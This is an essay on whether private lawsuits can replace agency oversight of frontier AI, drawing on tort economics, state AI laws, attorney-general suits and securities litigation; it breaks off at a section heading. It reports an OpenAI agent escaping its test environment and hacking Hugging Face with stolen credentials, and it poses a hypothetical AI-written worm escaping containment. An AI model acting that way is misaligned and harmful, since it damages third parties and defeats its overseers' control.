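# Can private lawsuits replace agency oversight of advanced AI?

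## How private enforcement works and who oversees advanced AI now

In private enforcement, private people, firms or groups sue to make others obey the law or pay for the harm they cause. In agency oversight, a public body writes rules, inspects, licenses and imposes penalties, much of it before anyone gets hurt. Many dangerous industries in the United States face both. For example, a federal agency regulates airlines before any crash happens, and passengers' families can sue the airline after one. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) names nuclear power, driving and food production as other fields subject to both.

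Advanced AI has developed with very little agency oversight. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked into another AI company. Four months later, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter in which the Colorado Democrat told the two candidates to lead the Senate that the chamber "is acting too slowly" on AI. A person whom a developer injures can already sue under ordinary state law, which raises the question of whether private lawsuits could do some or all of the work for AI that agencies do in other industries.

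### Rules beforehand, damages afterwards

An agency decides what precautions a company must take, checks whether the company takes them, and can punish a breach even if nobody was harmed. Under a licensing scheme, it can also refuse a company permission to start. A court acts only after a plaintiff sues over an injury, and the judge then decides whether the defendant owes the plaintiff money for the loss. Lawsuits prevent harm indirectly, through deterrence. A company that expects to pay for harm, or expects a judge to order it to stop, has a reason not to cause the harm.

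Private lawsuits over AI rely mostly on tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as carelessly injuring someone. Its default standard is negligence, under which the defendant pays if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. For a few activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, courts apply strict liability, under which the defendant pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably join this list, though courts seldom add to it. In bad cases, a court may also award punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's loss meant to punish the defendant and deter others.

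Lawsuits over injuries have several advantages as a way to oversee AI. Legislatures don't have to foresee each danger, because companies already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. Judges and juries decide each case on its facts, whereas an agency has to keep rewriting its rules as the technology changes. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that companies may find it harder to lobby many courts in many states than one central office. However, courts act late and address only the harms that someone brings to them.

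### The steps from an injury to prevention

For a lawsuit to prevent harm, several things have to go right. In a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues' article, researchers at an AI company test a new model's abilities by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. Suppose one of those machines held a dentist's patient records.

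1. The victim suffers harm and notices where it came from. The dentist knows that the records are gone but may have no idea that an AI model wrote the worm, let alone whose model.
2. The law lets the victim sue. The dentist needs standing: a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A suit over the breach of a particular statute also needs a private right of action, an entitlement to sue under that statute. (Environmental statutes often grant one in the form of the citizen suit, which lets private people enforce a public law.) Tort needs no such grant, though Congress can displace state tort law, an effect known as preemption. And if the loss is too small to justify a lawyer, the dentist may depend on a class action, one lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims.
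3. The complaint survives a motion to dismiss. At this stage the judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides whether they would add up to a legal wrong. A judge who thinks that nobody could have foreseen this sort of damage can end the case here.
4. Discovery yields proof. In discovery each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. The dentist needs the company's test logs and internal messages, since nobody outside saw the worm escape.
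5. The plaintiff shows fault and causation: the containment fell short of reasonable care, and the dentist lost the records because of it.
6. The company can pay. One dentist is no trouble. Millions of claims might come to more than the company owns, and a defendant that cannot pay what a court awards is judgment-proof.
7. Other developers see all this coming and tighten their own containment. Without this step the dentist has some money and nobody is any safer.

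The chances of success at each step multiply. As an illustration, if each of the first six steps succeeds four times in five, independently of the others, about 26 percent of injuries end in payment. A company that sets its safety budget by the damages it expects to pay will then take account of only about a quarter of the harm it does. A single weak step lowers the figure sharply: if one of the six succeeds only one time in ten and the other five are unchanged, it drops to about 3 percent.

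In practice, most viable tort claims settle before judgment, so a developer may pay even if no plaintiff has proved anything. The threat of a long, expensive case can by itself change a company's behavior. But both sides base the settlement amount on how they expect the remaining steps to go, so a weak step lowers that amount too.

Agency oversight also depends on several conditions. A legislature must give agencies powers and money, their staff must understand the technology and keep some distance from the companies, and officials must be willing to enforce the rules. For frontier AI, the federal government has barely begun to meet these conditions.

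### What public oversight exists

*Toward a Federal Framework*, an August 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces federal AI policy. The Trump administration set out to remove AI regulation, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws. The administration wavered in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered having the government review such models before release, but the June order set up only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to models.

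The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release. The government has also used compulsion at least once, when it issued an export control directive on June 12 that blocked people without US citizenship from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. But export controls restrict who may have a technology and don't require developers to build it carefully.

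The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, looks more like an enforcer. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It is relying on its general power over business conduct.

Other governments also rely on voluntary measures. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

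Three of those jurisdictions are American states. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois its AI Safety Act in mid-2026. The accounting firm KPMG compares the three laws in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, currently a few companies. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage.

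| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
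| Who may sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The last row is the most relevant here. KPMG's comparison lists no claim under these statutes for injured members of the public, and the only private suit it lists is for employees who report dangers. It also lists no power to license a model or to hold back a release on safety grounds. The penalties are small as well, since a million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. A large tort judgment could easily worry a developer more than these penalties do.

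John Bailey defends this light approach in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Mandatory transparency was also what could pass. CSIS recounts that California's governor vetoed a much heavier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before the final versions. Illinois kept a form of that requirement.

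### The attorneys general go to court

State attorneys general have sued OpenAI without waiting for AI statutes. The law firm Benesch points out that they can use their states' existing consumer protection laws. Florida sued in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed, each in its own courts, with complaints that share counsel and long identical passages. The main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarize it in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The complaints cite chatbots that encouraged violence, suicide and delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous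 agents.

California's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, deals more directly with the dangers specific to frontier models. It concerns the July incident, in which OpenAI's agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance under state law because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its safety promises are deceptive. Boone reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that since July it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

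It would be easy to count these cases as evidence for the power of lawsuits, and in one sense they are. But they are not private litigation. An attorney general is a public officer who sues in the state's name, with public money. He or she does not have to find a client or show a personal injury, and so largely avoids the first two steps at which the dentist might fail. If Bonta gets his order, public enforcement will have worked by way of a court. Whether a private plaintiff could have got the same order would remain open. (Private plaintiffs filed five suits of their own against OpenAI in the same week of October.)

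The attorneys general are not typical regulators either. They don't license AI companies or keep inspectors in their laboratories, and in these cases they acted only after the events at issue. In his complaint, Bonta concedes that the full extent of the alleged violations is unknown, which he attributes to OpenAI's lack of transparency.

### What Congress may do

Federal law could soon change all this. A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but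 none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators had a stronger draft that would override state AI laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Democrats won both houses in the November midterms. Within days they were preparing a large batch of AI bills for the new Congress, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). None of these proposals was law in early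 December. Any of them would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Some could remove rights to sue while giving new powers to an agency.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that lawsuits could fill the gap may mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that lawsuits are a full substitute, so that courts alone would prevent about as much harm as a competent agency and the country could do without the agency. For that to be true, the whole chain must hold for every serious kind of harm, so the claim fails if the chain reliably breaks for even one important kind. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it breaks for at least two. The first is catastrophic harm, because the prospect of damages gives a company no further reason for care once the harm would exceed everything it could pay. The second is harm, such as election interference,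 that spreads so thinly or so widely that no single victim has a strong case. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law for frontier AI if they had to pick one.

A more modest view is that lawsuits are a stopgap, doing part of an agency's work until an agency exists, so they need only be better than nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept this version. But a tort claim can take years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, and frontier developers now release new models every few months. A verdict on a 2026 model could easily come after people have stopped using the model and long after Congress has acted. Defenders of the stopgap can answer that developers respond to the threat of a verdict well before there is one. That seems right, but developers would have to predict how courts will treat general-purpose AI, and in 2024 there was hardly any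 case law on which to base a prediction.

Lawsuits may instead complement agency oversight, each making the other more effective. Regulators' rules give juries a definite standard for judging reasonable care. The prospect of damages makes breaking a rule more expensive, which helps most where inspectors would struggle to catch the breach. Of the three possibilities, this is the easiest to believe but the least useful to a country without an agency. The closest thing American plaintiffs now have to a benchmark is the safety plan that California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish. If a developer ignored its own plan, an injured person would have a decent argument that it was negligent, even if no attorney general sued over the breach.

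## When the threat of a lawsuit prevents harm

In a simple economic model, a company takes a precaution if the precaution costs less than it saves in expected liability. Expected liability is the chance of harm, times the chance that a victim sues successfully, times the amount the company can pay.

### How much care a company will buy

Suppose an AI company runs a 2 percent risk of an accident that would do $100 million of harm. Tighter containment would cost $0.5 million and cut the risk to 1 percent. This is worth the cost to society, because taking one percentage point off the risk of a $100 million loss is worth $1 million. But victims would sue successfully only 30 percent of the time, and the company has only $50 million. Tighter containment would therefore save the company 1 percent of 30 percent of $50 million, or $0.15 million, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't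 adopt it.

Solving only one of the two problems would not be enough. If the company had ample money but the chance of a successful suit stayed at 30 percent, containment would save it $0.3 million. If victims always won but the company still had only $50 million, containment would save it $0.5 million, and it would only break even. The 30 percent figure is not especially pessimistic. If the dentist whose records a worm destroyed had a four-in-five chance of success at each of the first five steps, the chance of clearing all five would be about 33 percent.

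The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gave the general form. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society wants the level of care that minimizes

x + p(x) · h

A company that faces a probability q of suit and has assets y will instead minimize

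x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

where min{h, y} is the harm or the assets, whichever is smaller. The two expressions match only if suit is certain and the company can pay for everything. Otherwise the company spends too little. A company worth $50 million, for instance, takes the same care against a $100 million accident as against a $100 billion one.

These expressions describe strict liability. Under negligence, a precaution that brings the company up to reasonable care eliminates its expected liability. If courts counted containment as part of reasonable care, buying it would save the company in the example $0.3 million (2 percent of 30 percent of $50 million). That is still less than the cost of containment, but it is twice the saving under strict liability.

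Negligence is weaker at limiting how often a company does the dangerous thing, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*. Suppose the company buys the containment for every model it releases and the courts work perfectly. The company spends $0.5 million on care for each release and owes nothing more. Strangers bear the remaining 1 percent risk of a $100 million loss, an expected loss of $1 million. A release that earns the company $0.8 million will go ahead even though its full cost is $1.5 million. Under strict liability, the company would also have to cover the expected $1 million loss, so it would cancel the release. Negligence has the same weakness with any care that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror.

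### When an agency does better

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) lists four factors for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, how likely the injurer is to escape suit, and how much the system costs to run.

The formula already includes the ability to pay and the chance of suit. Another factor is knowledge. No official can judge whether a particular backyard tree will fall on the neighbor's garage, so liability works well for falling trees, but a health agency may understand a carcinogen better than the factory that uses it. Liability also saves on running costs, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors also have to visit companies that would never have hurt anyone. But the lawsuits that do happen are expensive. Shavell (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Law*, estimated that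 it costs more than a dollar to deliver a dollar to a victim.

An agency can require containment even if no one would sue or the company has few assets. But in the 1983 model, officials can't see how dangerous each party is, so the best they can do is set a single standard that suits the average party. Safe parties then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little.

Shavell illustrates the trade-off with parties whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, spread evenly across that range. If regulation is used alone, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. The table gives his results for three combinations of a party's assets and its chance of being sued.

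| Assets | Chance of suit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard if both apply | Parties that spend more because of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those who would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those who would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the top two rows, combining lawsuits with a standard works better than using either alone. Fear of being sued makes the more dangerous parties spend more than the standard requires, so officials can set it lower and spare the safer ones some needless expense. In the bottom row, lawsuits add nothing because the threat of being sued is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard.

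Shavell concludes that using regulation and liability together is generally best, and notes that most risky activities face both. But the exception in the bottom row matters for AI, because skeptics of AI lawsuits expect victims to sue rarely and the worst harms to cost more than developers own. If they are right, lawsuits might be a poor complement to an agency as well as a poor substitute for one. However, the model assumes that everyone obeys the standard, so it leaves out how damages help an agency deal with hidden rule-breaking.

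Frontier AI also differs from Shavell's model in a way that favors an agency. Officials in his model must write one rule for many parties they know little about. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could examine each one separately if it had staff with the expertise to do so.

### Private reasons to sue

In the formula, the chance of suit is fixed, but in practice it depends on what victims and their lawyers decide for their own reasons. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, argues that those reasons differ from the public interest because plaintiffs ignore both the legal costs their suits impose on other people and the benefit of making others more careful. There can therefore be too many lawsuits or too few.

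Suppose a company's AI agent destroys a customer's files, causing a $10,000 loss, and a lawsuit would cost each side $4,000. Under strict liability, the customer sues. If no sensible precaution could have prevented the loss, the two sides spend $8,000 to move $10,000 between them without making anyone safer.

Suppose 10,000 customers each face a one-in-ten risk of losing $1,000, and the company could remove the risk for $100,000. The expected harm is $1 million, so the company should pay for the fix. But no customer will spend $4,000 on a lawsuit to recover $1,000, and the company knows it. If customers could credibly threaten to sue, the company would fix the fault and no one would need to sue. A class action can sometimes make that threat credible.

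People can sue for private reasons over conduct that may benefit the public, as a September 2026 case shows. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the executives made an illegal agreement among competitors and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

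A subscriber stands to lose part of the value of a monthly plan. If Amodei is right about the danger, the people a rushed model might injure stand to lose much more, and many of them have never paid for a chatbot. The plaintiffs have no financial reason to consider them.

That doesn't make the suit wrong, because rivals who agree to hold back their products usually do it for profit. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that private, self-serving agreements are themselves a danger to AI safety. The plaintiffs also say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But the court's job is to decide whether the companies broke competition law, and nobody in the case is responsible for deciding how fast AI should develop. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, the sort of request an expert agency could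 weigh. Fortune reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

### Evidence from car crashes

The ideal test of deterrence would give some people immunity from suit and count the accidents. American states did something close to this with drivers. Massachusetts adopted no-fault car insurance in 1971, and by 1975 sixteen states had it. Under a no-fault system, a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries no matter who caused the crash, and most such states let victims sue only if the injury passes a threshold of cost or severity. Knowledge at Wharton reports that 70 percent of crash victims in no-fault states could not bring a tort claim, ranging from 48 percent in Massachusetts to 79 percent in Hawaii. If fear of a lawsuit makes people drive more carefully, traffic deaths should have risen in these states.

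Early studies disagreed about whether no-fault insurance laws increased traffic deaths. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, list one study that found more deaths, another that repeated the same analysis with data from a longer period and found the opposite, and two that found no significant effect. They think this work didn't separate the effects of two reforms. States that adopted no-fault generally made insurance compulsory at the same time, and compulsory insurance can itself change how people drive.

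To separate the two, Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but kept ordinary lawsuits, using data on all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year, and they found that a sudden rise in deaths didn't make a state more likely to adopt no-fault. They estimate that limiting lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent.

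*The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) also found a significant increase in deaths under no-fault. Knowledge at Wharton reports an estimated increase of between 5.5 and 9.9 percent. The study covered every state from 1968 to 1994 and allowed for the possibility that states with unusual accident records were more likely to choose no-fault.

Six percent is more notable than it may seem, because any effect of liability is hard to find in driving. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, since they could be hurt themselves, and most have insurance that would pay the damages. An AI company doesn't share its victims' injuries, so more of its reason for care has to come from the law. But lawsuits may also be a weaker threat to AI developers. It is usually obvious which cars were involved in a crash, so a suit against a driver has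 a high chance of success until a no-fault law cuts it, whereas the chance may be low from the start for a suit against an AI developer.

Cohen and Dehejia also looked at whether insurance itself makes drivers less careful. Where ordinary lawsuits remained, compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of about 13 percent. They used these laws to isolate the effect of having insurance, and estimated that each one-percentage-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2 percent. This finding is less certain than the one about no-fault. It loses statistical significance when they look only at the years close to a law's passage, and some of their direct estimates show the laws raising deaths while others show the laws lowering them.

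### Whether liability should come first for AI

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues, who would use injury suits mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil starts from the fact that developers create risks which other people bear. Carbon dioxide emissions pose the same problem, and the usual remedy is a tax. The harm from each ton is fairly easy to estimate, but nobody can trace a particular climate disaster to a particular emission. Weil thinks the reverse is true of AI, because officials can't put a price on one company's conduct in advance, but people can often trace an injury to a system and its developer after it happens.

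Van der Merwe and colleagues are less sure that victims can trace harm to its source, since some, like the dentist, may never learn that AI played a part. Whether they can depends on the case. Hugging Face knows whose agent broke into its servers, but the victim of a phishing email seldom knows who or what wrote it. Liability will therefore give developers much better reasons to prevent harms that victims can trace than harms they can't.

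Weil's best argument is that an agency can order companies to follow established safety practices, but no adequate ones exist for very capable AI. Nobody yet knows how to build such a system to be reliably safe. A company that must pay for its accidents has a reason to look for better practices. In Weil's view, only strict liability provides this reason, because under negligence a developer can defend itself by showing that it used well-established techniques. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip justified the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Shavell identified this weakness in negligence, and here it applies to the decision to build a risky model at all.

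Developers' knowledge helps only if they draw the right conclusions from it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies most eager to press ahead may be those that most underrate the danger. Shavell's model supports their point, because in it regulation does better and liability worse when companies underestimate a risk that officials see correctly. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that under negligence a company may avoid testing its AI models, or avoid writing down the results, since a record of known dangers helps plaintiffs. Strict liability largely solves the records problem, because a plaintiff no longer has to prove carelessness, but it doesn't correct a company's overconfidence.

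To address overconfidence, Weil proposes that legislatures require liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up the money instead. Weil admits that this is something of a hybrid. It is in effect a license granted by an underwriter instead of an inspector, and some public body would have to stop companies that deployed without cover. If Cohen and Dehejia are right about drivers, insurance without supervision can make people less careful, so much would also depend on how closely insurers monitored their clients. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers normally cap payouts and may be unable to insure the largest AI risks.

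Weil's other main argument is that liability does not require people to agree beforehand about how dangerous AI is. An agency can write a strict rule only once enough people accept that the danger justifies the cost, and AI experts disagree about whether the danger is imminent or imaginary. A liability rule can be written without first estimating the danger, because the amount developers pay depends on how much damage AI turns out to do.

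Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), he writes that the technology and the social norms around it are too unsettled for tort to serve as the main tool, and that judges without deep technical knowledge could steer AI development in ways nobody intended. Weil replies that officials' limited expertise is a bigger problem for regulation than for liability. A regulator has to guess how a system might fail, whereas a jury knows how it did fail and can hear experts from both sides. Under strict liability, the jury also doesn't have to decide how much care was reasonable, which is the most technical question.

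This reply seems right for ordinary injuries. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because Weil would have juries award punitive damages for disasters that nearly happened, which would require them to estimate the risks that experts dispute.

Frazier's second objection is that developers could face different rules in each state. In mid-2025, legislators, mostly at state level, were considering more than a thousand AI bills. Only large developers can afford lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules, so he wants Congress to prevent such a patchwork. Weil answers that strict liability has no compliance checklist that could differ from state to state, and that it gives developers the same reason in every state to make their systems safe enough to be worth the liability risk.

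States could still differ over who pays, as they already do over gun makers' liability for mass shootings. A 2025 Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would let a bystander recover damages from the developer when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. The bystander could recover only if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct. A neighboring state might leave the victim to bear the same loss. These differences would complicate a developer's forecasts, though probably less than fifty different testing rules would.

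Dean Ball is more worried about what liability would do to innovation. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, he observes that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and cell phone towers all had some protection from lawsuits, and that software has mostly escaped tort law. He expects courts to apply it to AI eventually. He would rather have developers accept a regulator, or meet recognized standards, and get protection from suits in return. He also sketches a system in which AI agents negotiate a contract for each commercial use, dividing the risk between developer and customer.

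Van der Merwe and colleagues objected that AI also brings benefits for which developers never get paid, so making them bear every cost could stop worthwhile innovation. Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and proposes that the government subsidize the unpaid benefits directly. This could work in theory, but it relies on Congress to match the subsidies to the benefits.

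A more obvious gap in contracts is that bystanders don't sign them. A customer harmed by a chatbot can at least switch to a competitor, but a stranger whose identity an AI agent steals has no such leverage. This is why Weil considers harm to third parties the strongest case for liability. Ball would allow the contracts to include compensation for outsiders, but the outsiders would have no part in the negotiation. He also says his contract system would not suit catastrophic risks. He thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs.

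The think tank R Street is the harshest critic of the courts. Its *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* estimates that lawyers and overhead account for 70 to 80 cents of every dollar the tort system costs. Shavell's estimate implies only that the share is more than half. The essay also argues that other companies learn little from lawsuits because confidentiality agreements hide the useful details. That is a serious problem for deterrence, because a developer can't easily learn from a competitor's accident without knowing what went wrong.

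R Street objects that people use weak claims to extort settlements, and that arbitration clauses and class action rules shut out people with real injuries. Both objections can be true, since Shavell's argument allows for too many suits of one kind and too few of another. But the second is a reason to make suing easier for some people. R Street would instead rely on disclosure, industry standards and certification so that customers can reward careful developers, which would again leave bystanders with little protection.

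Weil concedes that tort law has several limits besides election interference. For example, it can't slow a race between companies. In Weil's example, Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system hurts someone, but no court would make Meta pay for the injury. Developers may also be unable to defend their systems against a foreign government's hackers, however much they stand to lose, so Weil would accept some direct regulation and public help with security.

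Weil also agrees that courts make new law too slowly for AI. He proposes that legislatures enact strict liability and compulsory insurance before accidents happen, so that companies can plan ahead. This brings him closer to van der Merwe and colleagues, who also want legislation to clarify what developers owe, but it makes his proposal a weaker substitute for an agency, because a Congress that hasn't managed to regulate frontier AI would have to pass a liability law instead. State legislatures could act first, unless Congress preempts them, and passing a liability statute is probably easier than creating an agency with a staff and a budget. Until a legislature passes one, most injured bystanders will have to rely on negligence, which by Weil's own account gives developers little reason to do more than follow established practice.

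## The securities record: investor suits beside a public regulator

When a publicly traded company misleads its investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalize it, and the investors can sue it over the same conduct. Both kinds of enforcement have operated together for about fifty years, so securities fraud offers some of the best evidence on what private lawsuits can add to an American regulator's work.

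Securities law is also a favorable case for lawsuits. Unlike the dentist whose records a worm destroyed, an investor can see the loss when a share price falls on a particular day after a particular announcement, and class actions are routine. If investor suits still need an agency's help, AI injury suits probably need it more.

### How a securities class action works

Congress created the SEC in 1934 and gave it sole authority to enforce the general ban on misleading investors. Investors could sue only over misstatements in a public offering of shares. In *Are Securities Class Actions “Supplemental” to SEC Enforcement?*, Correia and Klausner trace the modern class action to a 1971 Supreme Court decision that the general ban implicitly gave investors a right to sue. Congress, the courts and the SEC have since defended these suits as a supplement to enforcement by an agency with limited resources.

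A suit usually begins within weeks or even days of bad news about a company. A law firm files it on behalf of everyone who bought shares at the allegedly inflated price, and normally names the company, its chief executive and its chief financial officer as defendants. The firm pays all the costs and typically takes 25 to 30 percent of any money recovered. To win, the investors must prove that the defendants made a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important, that they did so deliberately or with extreme recklessness, and that the statement caused the investors' losses.

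Companies complained that lawyers were suing whenever a share price dropped, hoping for a quick settlement. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under the Act, a complaint must set out specific facts that strongly suggest intent or extreme recklessness, or the judge will dismiss it. The Act also generally bars discovery until the judge has ruled on any motion to dismiss.

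Correia and Klausner illustrate the effect of these rules with a hypothetical email in which a chief financial officer tells the chief executive that quarterly revenues are overstated by 25 percent. Investors can't obtain that email until their case survives the motion to dismiss, and the case may not survive without it. They have to build the complaint from what outsiders can find, such as corrected accounts, share sales by executives, former employees and news reports. The SEC can demand the email before it files anything, and it spends about two years investigating a typical case.

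The Act seems to have made lawyers choose cases more carefully. Several studies that Correia and Klausner review found that, after 1995, lawyers were more likely to sue, and judges less likely to dismiss, when a company had corrected its accounts, its managers had sold shares or the SEC had brought its own case. But a well-hidden fraud may leave none of these outwardly visible signs, so the Act probably screens out some good cases.

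Investors and their lawyers seldom discover fraud on their own. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part in exposing them than investors, auditors or the SEC, which uncovered only about 7 percent. Private suits therefore depend on other people, including some at other agencies, to bring out the facts.

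### Which companies investors sue

Correia and Klausner tested whether private lawyers choose the cases that the SEC would choose if it had more staff. They collected 1,738 restatements, in which companies corrected their past accounts, from 2000 to 2011. Investors sued over 515 of them, more than twice the 232 on which the SEC acted. Both pursued the same company in 207 cases, so the SEC acted alone in only 25.

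Private suits were less impressive in their choice of targets. Correia and Klausner used a score from 0 to 99 for the quality of each company's accounting. A score 10 points lower raised the chance of an SEC action by about one percentage point, a substantial increase given an average chance of 8 to 10 percent. It had no significant effect on the chance of a class action without an accompanying SEC case. The chance of such a suit rose instead with investors' losses, by about 0.6 percentage points for each additional percentage point that the company's shares had fallen.

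The gap was widest among large companies. Correia and Klausner ranked the companies that the SEC had left alone by how likely it would have been to act, judging by its other cases. Among small companies, 56 to 63 percent of class actions fell in the top fifth of this ranking, compared with only about 35 percent among large ones. If lawyers had picked at random, the figure would be 20 percent. So lawyers do consider the strength of a case, but they seem to accept a weaker one if the defendant is big. With two other measures of accounting quality, merit did help predict even the suits without an SEC case.

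Choi and Pritchard judged private lawyers more favorably in *SEC Investigations and Securities Class Actions* (2016). They compared companies that faced only an SEC investigation with companies that faced only a class action. After the suspected violation became public, investors showed more concern about hidden information at the class-action companies, and more of those companies' top officers resigned. Choi and Pritchard concluded that private suits are targeted at least as precisely as SEC investigations.

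The two results conflict less than they appear to. Correia and Klausner compared private lawyers' suits with the cases the SEC filed after investigating, whereas Choi and Pritchard looked at SEC investigations, many of which never lead to a case. In fiscal 2025 alone the SEC closed 1,095 matters without bringing one, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). Lawyers also wait for a large fall in the share price before suing, so their cases are bound to look serious when judged by the market's reaction. The SEC probably picks better cases than the lawyers do once it has seen the documents, but before then its guesses may be no better than theirs.

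### Who pays

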